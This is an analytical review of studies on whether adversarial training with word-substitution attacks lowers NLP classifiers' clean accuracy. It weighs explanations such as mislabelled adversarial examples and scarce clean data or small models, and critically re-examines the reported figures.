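The last is the difference between loss and accuracy. Training usually minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability a classifier assigns to the correct label, whereas accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Suppose that, in a task with two labels, one model gives the correct label a probability of 99% on eight reviews and 45% on two others. Its accuracy is 80% and its average loss is 0.17. Another model gives the correct label 80% on all ten, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average loss is 0.22. Retraining that makes a model less confident could therefore raise both clean accuracy and clean loss.

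The gains reported for shares below 30% may be real, but they would depend on the amount of data and how the model is trained. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, adding adversarial examples in any share would not lower the clean loss.

### Trade-offs in text classifiers

Jia and colleagues trained text classifiers on almost exactly this objective. They allowed an attacker to replace any word of a film review with one of up to eight near-synonyms. This gives the median review in their dataset, IMDB, about 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test one by one. They therefore calculated an upper limit on the loss that any version could cause. For each word, they took the smallest box in the space of word vectors that contains the word and all its substitutes. They then worked out, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values that each part of the network could take. Training minimised

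(1 − κ) × clean loss + κ × upper limit on the worst-case loss

where κ is a loss weight. On IMDB, this raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under a strong word-substitution attack from 7.9% to 75.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, a simpler network went from 40.5% to 75.0% under attack and from 83% to 79% on clean text. This is the 2019 paper that Ni and colleagues cite in support of their peak, and its main results are losses of 8 and 4 points.

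Jia and colleagues varied the maximum κ from 0.01 to 1 and measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on 1,000 reviews. They conclude that giving up some clean accuracy can make a model much more robust. Their curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it connects only the models that no other model beat on both measures. Any such curve slopes downwards, regardless of how the other models performed. They also tried adding between 1 and 64 randomly altered copies of each review, so adversarial examples made up 50% to 98% of the training data if random alterations count as adversarial. This never produced high robustness, and accuracy under attack was 35.2% with four copies.

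The robust network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network managed on reviews it had never seen. Making it wider or deeper did not help. A shortage of data would normally produce a good fit to the training set and a poor fit to new text, so the drop in accuracy seems to come from the objective or from the difficulty of minimising it. Training for provable robustness may also account for part of the drop, because the calculated limit on the loss can be well above the worst loss an attacker could cause.

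Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary adversarial retraining. Their attack picks the synonyms that move a text's internal representation furthest towards the boundary between two labels. They continued training networks already trained on clean data, and in each epoch they added new adversarial examples that the current network misclassified. Clean accuracy fell gradually from epoch to epoch on IMDB, but not on AG News.

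The share of adversarial examples probably does not explain the difference between the datasets. If the attack worked as well on training texts as on test texts, adversarial examples made up about 45% of the data in the first epoch on both datasets, and less later as the networks became harder to fool. The attack also did not destroy more of the evidence in the film reviews. Crowdworkers labelled 92% of 100 original reviews correctly and 90% of the altered versions, while for news items their accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. If lost evidence caused the trade-off, it should have been clearer on AG News. Meng and Wattenhofer describe no control in which they continued training on clean data alone, so accuracy on IMDB could also have fallen because of too many epochs on 25,000 reviews.

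### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats the trade-off as normal. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says that making a model robust often lowers its clean accuracy, and lists half a dozen methods for reducing the loss. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), a setting in the loss function trades clean accuracy against robustness on film reviews and Yahoo questions, but the strength of the effect depends on the type of network. A small question-answering model in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) answered 63.54% of clean questions correctly when 10% of its training examples were adversarial, and 62.85% when 20% were.

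The reported loss of clean accuracy is often small and bears little relation to the robustness gained. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of roughly 1 to 2% for five classifiers that judge whether Arabic text is positive or negative. For one of them, MARBERT, retraining raised after-attack accuracy by 48.4 points on paraphrased sentences but by only 0.8 points on spellings that imitate other dialects. The results table repeats the clean accuracies from before retraining, so it does not show how much each classifier lost.

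In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra training that makes a model more accurate also makes it easier to fool. They trained ten models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias, either directly on 600 examples or after a first round on 12,000 examples of a related kind of bias. In their averaged results, the first round raised clean accuracy in 20 of 30 cases, and the attack success rate also rose in 18 of those. But it rose in 7 of the 10 cases where accuracy fell, too. The extra training usually made models more vulnerable whether or not it made them more accurate, which a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness would not explain.

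Turbal and colleagues then trained seven models on all three datasets in turn, with and without a 10% share of adversarial examples. They conclude that adversarial examples lower clean accuracy and raise robustness, but their tables are less clear. For GPT-2-large, the TextFooler figures are identical with and without adversarial examples, presumably because of a copying error. Among the other six models in that table, clean accuracy straight after training on each dataset was lower with adversarial examples in 13 of 18 comparisons. After all three rounds, it was higher with them in 11 of 18, so the adversarial examples may have helped the models retain what they had learned earlier. In one case, after training on hate speech, BERT did worse on both measures with adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 75.8% instead of 78.1%, and the A2T attack succeeded 33.9% of the time instead of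 30.6%.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes a better-controlled test. It fine-tuned Laya, a model that assigns a text to one of several listed options, on 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 attacked ones, so attacked examples made up 21% of the training data. The control replaced them with 761 unaltered copies of existing examples to keep the amount of training the same. The test covered four kinds of attack and a mixture of all four. Compared with the control, clean accuracy fell by 0.0 to 1.9 points across the five versions, but every 95% interval includes zero. The interval for the mixture runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5, so the test rules out a large gain from the mixture but cannot distinguish a moderate loss from none.

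The best evidence that robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy comes from models that score texts instead of labelling them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied two kinds of search model, which find or rank passages, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. They added a penalty for scoring an altered text too highly, or trained on slightly shifted word vectors, and varied the strength of this extra training. At medium strength, loss on unaltered held-out texts was lower than without adversarial training in 17 of 18 combinations of model and method, and equal in the other. For the ranking model with several methods combined, this loss fell from 0.660 to 0.640, and the success rate of an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence fell from 21.1% to 0.3%.

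Tamber and colleagues aimed to choose the medium strength that minimised this same held-out loss, which biases the figure downwards. On separate benchmarks, which are a fairer test, the search models improved in 9 of 12 combinations and got worse in one, while the reward models improved in one of six and got slightly worse in four. The gain looks genuine, at least for the search models. The gap between loss and accuracy cannot explain it, because the loss also fell, which leaves finite data or imperfect optimisation as the explanation.

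The reward model with the strongest combined training did have a higher loss on clean data than the one without adversarial training. But when Tamber and colleagues used each model to train a chatbot, an AI judge preferred the first chatbot's answers in 46.5% of comparisons and the second's in 42.5%, and the rest were ties.

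## The view that faulty adversarial examples cause the loss

On this view, clean accuracy falls because many adversarial examples are bad training data. The attack has either garbled the text or changed its meaning so much that the original label is wrong. A larger share of adversarial examples puts more of this bad data into the training set. The view implies that if an attack never changed the correct answer, researchers could add any number of its examples without harm.

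### How a synonym swap changes the label

In the phrase "made a wonderful new friend", RJA-MMR replaced "wonderful" with "lovely", while BAE replaced it with "nasty". BAE's change lowered the classifier's confidence in the original emotion to 4.3%, but most people would no longer choose that emotion either. Retraining on BAE's version with the old label would teach the classifier to wrongly associate "nasty" with that emotion.

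*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million attacked texts, gives an example from another attack, IGA. IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", but the label stayed negative.

Attacks make these mistakes because they only estimate similarity of meaning. BAE and BERT-ATTACK use BERT to find words that fit the surrounding text, and "nasty" fits before "new friend" as well as "wonderful" does. The search makes the problem worse because an attack tries many swaps and keeps those that change the classifier's answer. If the classifier is reasonably good, a swap that reverses the meaning is among the most likely to change its answer.

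### Stricter limits on the swaps

Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label a person would give it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested this, along with GeneticAttack, a word-substitution attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Ten crowdworkers compared each altered text with its original and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4, but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than their originals. In one example, TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

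Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. Both versions compare words by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. TextFooler accepts a replacement word with a similarity as low as 0.5, while TFAdjusted requires at least 0.9. TFAdjusted also requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and altered passages, and it rejects swaps that introduce grammar errors. They chose both similarity limits based on human ratings.

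| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

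The limit on word similarity mattered most. Without it, TFAdjusted's success rate on the short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. The appendix of *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* shows ten randomly chosen attempts on these reviews, of which TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", a swap that TFAdjusted did not make.

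For the retraining test, Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 short film reviews in the training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers added each set separately to the original data, trained BERT for ten epochs and averaged five runs. TextFooler's examples lowered clean accuracy, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Morris and colleagues say that neither set affected accuracy strongly.

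This result matches the view's prediction, but the two training sets also differed in their share of adversarial examples. TextFooler's examples made up 43% of its enlarged set, while TFAdjusted's made up only 8% of its own. If a moderate share works best, we would expect the same result whatever the quality of the examples. A third set with 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have separated the two explanations.

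Morris and colleagues attacked the retrained models and found that neither set had made BERT significantly more robust. Jin and colleagues did report a gain, but robustness varied so much between runs that Morris's team suspects Jin's team may have trained only one model of each kind.

### How often the label survives

An altered text can be useful for training even if its meaning has changed, as long as its label is still right. CLARE's change from "live television" to "cable television" altered the facts of a news item, but the item was still a technology story. Studies that measure only whether the meaning changed therefore overstate the number of wrong labels.

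Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached the harshest verdict in *BERT is Robust!*, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid. They showed crowdworkers 100 single swaps from each of four attacks, with a few words of context, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. The average rating reached "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-ATTACK's and 3% of BAE's. They counted an adversarial example as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and treated the swaps as independent. Under these assumptions, a TextFooler example has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, 6% with two and 1% with three. They calculated the overall estimate by averaging over the number of swaps each attack made.

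In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 participants judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Nine attacks had altered some of the reviews, and participants were not told which ones. They gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 71.9% of altered ones.

Some of these disagreements have nothing to do with the attack, because participants also disagreed with the labels of 11.2% of the unaltered reviews. If they misjudged altered reviews equally often, and an attack reversed the correct label of a fraction r, then

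percentage given the original label = (1 − r) × 88.8% + r × 11.2%

Solving for r gives the last column of the table, which covers five of the attacks.

| Attack | Given the original label | Estimated labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 23% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 22% |

So although almost no TextFooler examples pass Hauser and colleagues' test of meaning, most of them seem to keep the right label.

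Other estimates of how often attacked texts keep their label vary widely, partly because studies use different rules to decide this. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* reports that when 20 volunteers judged the sentiment of texts altered by GeneticAttack, 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. Asthana and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate each of 5,581 attacked texts and found that about 81% of abusive comments kept their label, but only about half of the texts in the sentiment datasets did. They counted a positive or negative text as having lost its label if its median rating was neutral, which lowers the second figure.

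In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report that only around 10% of the adversarial examples they generated passed a test requiring at least four of five annotators to choose the original label. They also selected examples that fooled several models, which may have favoured texts whose meaning had changed.

Large language models may write better adversarial examples. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), human evaluators, though only two of them, judged such examples more valid and more natural than those of TextFooler and BAE. *PromptRobust* (2023) applied several older kinds of attack to the instructions given to language models. Five volunteers found at least 85% of the altered instructions acceptable.

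### What wrong labels do to a classifier

If the labels on the clean data are correct, the percentage of wrong labels in the whole training set is

wrong labels = share × percentage of adversarial examples with a wrong label

If 30% of adversarial examples have a wrong label, they make 3% of all training labels wrong when they are 10% of the data, and 15% when they are 50%. The other rows of this table use the estimates from Dyrmishi and colleagues' data.

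| Adversarial examples with a wrong label | Share of 10% | Share of 30% | Share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (TextFooler) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 22% (all nine attacks) | 2.2% | 6.6% | 11% |
| 30% | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| 43% (BAE) | 4.3% | 12.9% | 21.5% |

Random errors of this size do surprisingly little damage. Suppose that there are two labels, that a proportion q of texts of some kind are really positive, and that every label has the same probability e of being wrong. The proportion labelled positive in training is then

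q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × q

As long as e is below one half, this is above one half exactly when q is, so the majority label stays the same and a classifier with enough data would learn the same answers. The errors only make the majority harder to detect, because they multiply its lead by 1 − 2e. As a rule of thumb, n examples with random errors are about as useful as n × (1 − 2e)² correct ones.

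If 10,000 adversarial examples, 30% of them mislabelled, are added to 10,000 clean ones, the combined set is equivalent to about 20,000 × 0.7², or 9,800, correctly labelled examples, so the classifier loses almost nothing. If adversarial examples with the same error rate instead replace half of the clean ones, the resulting 10,000 examples are equivalent to only 4,900. The calculation overestimates both figures because it treats altered copies as new texts. It also ignores that large networks tend to memorise wrong labels when trained for many epochs.

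An attack's errors are not random, however. Suppose "nasty" appears in 20 clean reviews, all negative, and an attack inserts it into 30 positive reviews that keep their labels. Now 60% of the reviews containing "nasty" are labelled positive, even if adversarial examples make up only 1% of the data. This can happen easily because attacks tend to insert rare words. Hauser and colleagues found that the median word TextFooler inserted into AG News items occurred only 18 times in the training data, while the median word it replaced occurred 736 times. But rare words are also rare in the test set, so a classifier can learn something false about them and lose little clean accuracy.

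The loss was small in Hauser and colleagues' own retraining experiment. When they added 103,026 TextFooler examples to the AG News training set, making 46% of it adversarial, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 94.26%, a difference of about 24 of the 7,600 test items. On Yelp, it fell from 97.31% to 96.65%. If the 96% of TextFooler examples that failed their test of meaning had also been mislabeled, 44% of the labels in the enlarged AG News set would have been wrong, and a loss of 0.3 points would be very hard to explain.

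They also trained BERT on equal numbers of clean texts and copies with random swaps. In each copy, they replaced up to 40% of the words with neighbours from TextFooler's synonym vectors, favouring the less similar ones. After 12 epochs, clean accuracy on AG News was 94.82%, compared with 92.83% after 12 epochs with adversarial examples made against the current model. Clumsy wording alone therefore seems fairly harmless. The damage comes from choosing swaps that fool the model, though some of these make the text's label wrong and others make the text harder to classify while its label stays correct.

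### Stopping short of the decision boundary

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, tried to train on altered texts without losing accuracy. They first trained BERT only on adversarial versions of SST-2 sentences. It learned to label these almost perfectly, but its accuracy on clean sentences was only about 15%. They then undid the last swap in each adversarial example, so that the original model would classify it correctly again, and trained another model on the results. That model's clean accuracy was about 93%. They call the revised examples friendly because the texts approach the original model's decision boundary, the dividing line between its two labels, without crossing it.

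Wrong labels cannot explain an accuracy of 15%. With two labels, guessing gives about 50%, so the model had learned to give most sentences the opposite label. Well over half of the training labels would have to be wrong to cause this, but even Asthana and colleagues' strict count for SST-2 found that 51% of attacked texts kept their label. A better explanation is that every adversarial example contains words that the original model associates with the opposite label. A model trained only on such texts learns to reverse those associations, even if a person would accept every label.

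The 93% is also less surprising than it looks, because some friendly examples are the same as clean ones. If an attack needed only one swap, undoing that swap restores the original sentence.

In a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues added each kind of example to the clean data, then attacked the models with TextBugger, which uses misspellings as well as word swaps. They repeated the test with a form of training that also shifts the word vectors slightly, in up to 30 steps. Their full method, GAT, combines friendly examples with such shifts.

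| Examples added | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Clean accuracy, with shifts | After-attack accuracy, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 38.5% | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 92.2% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| Friendly | 92.7% | 44.4% | 92.7% | 53.8% |

Friendly examples did better on every measure, but the test set had only 872 sentences. Without vector shifts, the difference in clean accuracy between friendly and ordinary examples is about four sentences. With vector shifts, it is about 16, which is better evidence. On the longer IMDB reviews, ordinary adversarial examples did not lower clean accuracy, which was 91.4% with them and 91.2% without.

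### Shifting word vectors instead of swapping words

A language model represents each word as a vector, called an embedding. Researchers can shift these vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss. This doesn't replace any words, such as "wonderful" with "nasty", so the label should stay correct as long as the shift is small.

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on a small BERT model. They tested three methods that swap words during training, two that shift embeddings, and ordinary paraphrases made by translating reviews into another language and back. The table gives clean accuracy and the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks. They define success rate as successful attacks divided by all samples.

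| Training | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, short reviews | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 93.5% | 85.3% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Word swaps | 92.6–92.7% | 83.6–84.6% | 49.2–59.5% | 56.1–57.2% |
| Shifted embeddings | 93.2–93.8% | 86.5–86.6% | 66.2–71.4% | 60.5–61.5% |
| Back-translation | 93.4% | 85.0% | 41.6% | 56.5% |

All three word-swapping methods lowered clean accuracy. On IMDB, which has 25,000 test reviews, the loss was more than five standard errors. The better embedding method raised clean accuracy on both datasets, but embedding shifts gave little protection on the short reviews and made the models easier to fool on IMDB.

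Altinisik and colleagues suggest that word swaps hurt accuracy because some altered texts no longer match their labels, and that these noisy examples encourage overfitting. They did not check the labels, and the methods differ in other ways too. In the table, training with BERT-ATTACK gave about the same clean accuracy on IMDB as training with A2T, and one point more on the short reviews, which counts against their explanation. A2T takes its replacements from synonym vectors, as TextFooler does, so it should reverse fewer labels than BERT-ATTACK and, if they are right, reduce accuracy less.

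The results for back-translation support the view better. Back-translation rewrites whole sentences in context, which probably keeps the label correct more often, and it barely reduced accuracy. On IMDB, it also made the model more robust than any of the word-swapping methods did.

### Why cleaner examples may not settle the question

Filters remove useful examples along with faulty ones. TFAdjusted found only a ninth as many adversarial examples as TextFooler, and Hauser and colleagues point out that its limits also exclude swaps that people accept. The remaining examples may correct fewer of the model's real mistakes, so the retrained model may gain less robustness. But Zhu and colleagues' friendly examples improved after-attack accuracy slightly more than ordinary adversarial examples did, even though they no longer fooled the original model.

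Even if cleaner adversarial examples preserve clean accuracy, the reason could be that there are fewer of them or that they are closer to ordinary text. Wrong labels also cannot explain why a small share of adversarial examples would raise clean accuracy. They could only explain why the rise ends. The variety of the altered texts would produce the gain, and the harm from wrong labels would eventually outweigh it. Clean accuracy should then start to fall at a higher share for attacks that make fewer labels wrong.

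A direct test would keep the share of adversarial examples constant and use human judges instead of similarity limits to remove wrongly labelled examples. Researchers could check all 7,382 of Morris and colleagues' TextFooler examples, discard those whose original label no longer fits, and compare training on the rest with training on an equally large random sample of the full set. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgement, so three judgements per example would cost about $1,300. If both sets lowered clean accuracy equally, wrong labels would not be the cause.

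## The view that small models and scarce clean data cause the loss

On this view, adversarial examples lower clean accuracy only when a model has too few parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or too little clean text to learn from. The drop in accuracy should shrink as either grows. A large model with plenty of clean data could then learn from a large share of adversarial examples without losing clean accuracy.

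The number of parameters could matter because robustness requires a more complicated decision boundary. Imagine film reviews as points on a sheet of paper, with a straight line separating the positive ones from the negative ones. A robust model has to keep every altered version of a review on the same side as the original, so each point grows into a patch. A straight line may cut through some patches where a curve could go between them, and a model too simple to draw the curve will misclassify some reviews or their altered versions. The amount of clean data could matter because a model trained on few ordinary examples has less evidence about ordinary text, and adversarial examples can skew its predictions.

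### A small model that collapsed above 20%

The most direct support comes from *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, a January 2026 course project by Agniv Roy Choudhury and Vignesh Ponselvan Rajasingh at the University of Texas at Austin. They used two versions of ELECTRA, a family of language models that learn general English by spotting which words in a text another network has replaced. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters, and ELECTRA-base has 110 million, as many as the standard BERT model.

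Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-small for three epochs on mixtures of ordinary SQuAD questions and AddSent questions, whose passages contain a distracting sentence. They first used 1,779 AddSent examples, then repeated the experiment with a pool of 2,495 that added other distractions, such as negated statements and misleading numbers. The table gives exact match in percent.

| Share | AddSent | SQuAD | AddSent, larger pool | SQuAD, larger pool |
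|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 78.16 | – | – |
| 10% | 64.78 | 63.54 | 63.43 | 64.93 |
| 20% | 66.57 | 62.85 | 63.48 | 66.60 |
| 30% | 50.90 | 50.19 | 51.97 | 53.94 |
| 40% | 47.02 | 48.82 | 49.49 | 51.71 |
| 50% | 45.62 | 44.87 | 52.13 | 52.20 |

With the original pool, clean accuracy dropped by almost 15 points when 10% of the training data was adversarial and by 33 points at 50%. (For 40%, another of their tables gives 46.75 instead of 48.82.) Accuracy on AddSent's adversarial passages peaked at a share of 20%, and at 50% it was lower than with no adversarial training data. In Li and colleagues' experiment with T5, by contrast, F1 under attack was still rising at 40%.

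Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that ELECTRA-small lacks the capacity to learn the adversarial patterns while keeping what it knows about ordinary passages. To test this, they trained ELECTRA-base on data with a 20% share of adversarial examples. Its exact match score rose from 68.90% to 88.43% on AddSent and from 85.46% to 89.97% on SQuAD. They conclude that enough capacity eliminates the trade-off, and that 20% is the best share for both sizes. But they trained ELECTRA-base only at 20%, so it might have done better at 10% or 50%.

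### Too few parameters or too few examples?

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh do not give the sizes of most of their mixtures. If they put all 1,779 AddSent examples into each one and adjusted the clean data to reach the intended share, clean data became very scarce:

| Share | Clean examples | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,011 | 17,790 |
| 20% | 7,116 | 8,895 |
| 30% | 4,151 | 5,930 |
| 40% | 2,669 | 4,448 |
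| 50% | 1,779 | 3,558 |

For comparison, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists 87,599 training questions. At a 50% share, ELECTRA-small would have trained on a fiftieth of them. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh describe the make-up of only one mixture, and it fits this design fairly well. It combined the larger pool of 2,495 adversarial examples with 10,570 SQuAD questions, and an exact 20% share would have needed 9,980.

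The model's starting point also matters. For ELECTRA-base, they name Google's general version, which has not yet learned to answer SQuAD questions. If they started ELECTRA-small the same way, its fall from 78% to 64% when 10% of the training data was adversarial could simply be because it learned the task from a fifth as many examples as the baseline model.

The results with the larger pool also point to a shortage of data. Under this design, 40% more adversarial examples bring 40% more clean ones, and clean accuracy rose at every share, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. A model short of capacity should have had more trouble with the greater variety of distractions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh see a sign of this trouble at a share of 20%, where accuracy on AddSent fell from 66.57% to 63.48% with the larger pool. But ELECTRA-base lost almost as much, falling from 88.43% to 86.12%, so the drop was not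 limited to the small model.

Training-set size cannot explain every result. The 20% mixture would have had 8,895 examples with the original pool, and the 30% mixture would have had 8,317 with the larger pool. Despite these similar sizes, clean accuracy was 62.85% in one case and 53.94% in the other. The nine-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of test questions, but it could come from differences between training runs. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh list the number of runs among the study's limitations.

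In an older experiment, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on all the clean questions and an equal number of altered ones. It lost only 0.7 points of F1, although it is a weaker model than ELECTRA-small on clean questions. The distracting sentences were almost the same kind as those used with ELECTRA-small, so ELECTRA-small's 33-point loss is more likely due to the size of its clean training set than to its number of parameters. Training ELECTRA-small on only 1,779 clean questions would settle whether the adversarial examples did any harm. If it still scored about 45%, they did not.

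### Possible overlap between training and test questions

Another possible cause of ELECTRA-base's improvement is that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained it on the questions they later tested it on. Their training mixture included 10,570 SQuAD questions. Hugging Face lists exactly that number in the dataset's development set, which they also used to measure clean accuracy.

The scores make this more plausible. *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced the models, reports an exact match of 84.5% on the development set for ELECTRA-base and 89.7% for the best version with 335 million parameters. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's baseline of 85.46% is close to the ELECTRA-base figure. Their retrained ELECTRA-base scored 89.97%, slightly more than a model three times its size, after training on a mixture at most about a seventh as large as SQuAD's training set. Adversarial examples alone are unlikely to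 have produced that gain.

The AddSent score has a similar problem. Hugging Face lists 3,560 AddSent items, all for testing. The original training pool had 1,779 AddSent examples, one fewer than half that number, so Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh probably split the test set in two. Even if they tested only on the other half, the split may have leaked answers, because Jia and Liang made up to five versions of a question and a random split would put versions of the same question in both halves.

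Overlap remains an inference. Elsewhere Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh give 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture, clean and adversarial together, so the number may be a slip. The project has other inconsistencies. Its error analysis lists 2,089 mistakes in 3,560 AddSent items, or 41% correct, while the results table gives 54% for the same model. Overlap would have inflated ELECTRA-small's scores too, so it cannot explain that model's collapse. But it could account for much of ELECTRA-base's gain, which is the project's only evidence that more parameters remove the loss.

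### Scarce data without removing any

Appending adversarial examples to a small clean dataset tests this view more clearly. The CLARE experiment on AG News appended them to the full dataset and to a random tenth of it, and they made up about half of the training data in both cases. The table also shows CLARE's success rate against each model before and after retraining, and the standard error of clean accuracy on the 7,600 test items.

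| Model | Clean items | Change in clean accuracy | Standard error | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 120,000 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 79.1% | 61.1% |
| TextCNN | 120,000 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 92.7% | 82.4% |
| BERT | 12,000 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 96.1% | 83.8% |
| TextCNN | 12,000 | +2.0 | 0.42 | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Only the 2.0-point gain is clearly larger than the noise, and it occurred in the smaller model with the smaller dataset. If scarce data and few parameters caused the loss, that model should have had the largest loss. Contrary to Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* suggests that models with less capacity can benefit more from added adversarial examples.

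However, the same model gained the least robustness. CLARE still fooled it on 95.5% of attempts, perhaps because, as the experimenters suggest, it had too little data to generalize from. In this experiment, a shortage of data limited how much retraining improved robustness but did not cause retraining to lower accuracy on ordinary text.

*Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) varied the amount of clean data more widely. The paper's attack, MHA, takes a random walk through possible sentences. At each step it proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a word, and it is more likely to accept the change if the new sentence reads fluently and raises the classifier's confidence in a wrong label. One version only replaces words and also uses the classifier's gradients, which indicate how changing a word would affect the classifier's answer.

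They added 250 examples from this version to training sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 SNLI sentence pairs, and trained a new BiDAF network on each. They also tried 250 examples from GeneticAttack.

| Clean pairs | Adversarial share | Accuracy, clean data only | With MHA | With GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.8% | 65.8% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
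| 100,000 | 0.2% | 73.0% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report that all three gains from MHA are statistically significant (p < 0.02) and that less training data leads to larger gains. But the number of adversarial examples stayed at 250, so their share shrank as the clean data grew. The smaller gain at 100,000 pairs could come from the additional clean data or from the smaller share of adversarial examples.

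The gains are also suspiciously large for so few examples. Going from 30,000 to 100,000 clean pairs raised accuracy by 7.2 points. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs, a gain of 1.1 points at 30,000 would take about 6,000 more clean pairs, so each MHA example would have raised accuracy as much as 24 clean pairs. Part of the gain may therefore be luck, regardless of the p-values.

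Some of the MHA examples had wrong labels. In one pair, the first sentence described a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second described a male with a device near his mouth. MHA changed the second sentence to "a man has a device near his home", which no longer follows from the first. The classifier correctly changed its answer, but the attack counted the change as a success.

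These experiments make it unlikely that a simple shortage of clean data causes the loss. However, they covered only classification, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a large share of adversarial examples.

### How a correct example can make a model worse

Scarce data could also cause the loss in a subtler way. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding a correctly labeled example can make a model less accurate, even if the model is flexible enough to learn the true function.

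Suppose a model predicts how far a film's rating lies above the average from two words:

prediction = a × (1 if the review contains "wonderful") + b × (1 if it contains "film")

The correct values are a = 1 and b = 0, because "wonderful" adds one star and "film" adds nothing. The training data contain neither word, so many values of a and b fit equally well. Like many learning methods, this one picks the values closest to 0, so it sets both to 0.

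If we add one review that contains both words and is correctly rated one star above average, the model has to make a + b equal 1. The smallest values that do so, measured by the sum of their squares, are a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The model underrates "wonderful" by less than before, but it has started to give half a star for "film".

Whether this helps depends on which word is more common. Suppose 4% of reviews contain only "wonderful", 40% contain only "film", and hardly any contain both. The average squared error is then

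before: 0.04 × 1² + 0.40 × 0² = 0.04

after: 0.04 × 0.5² + 0.40 × 0.5² = 0.11

The extra review was correct, yet it nearly tripled the error. If the frequencies were reversed, the same review would lower the error from 0.40 to 0.11. With these true values, the extra review raises the error whenever "film" is more than three times as common as "wonderful".

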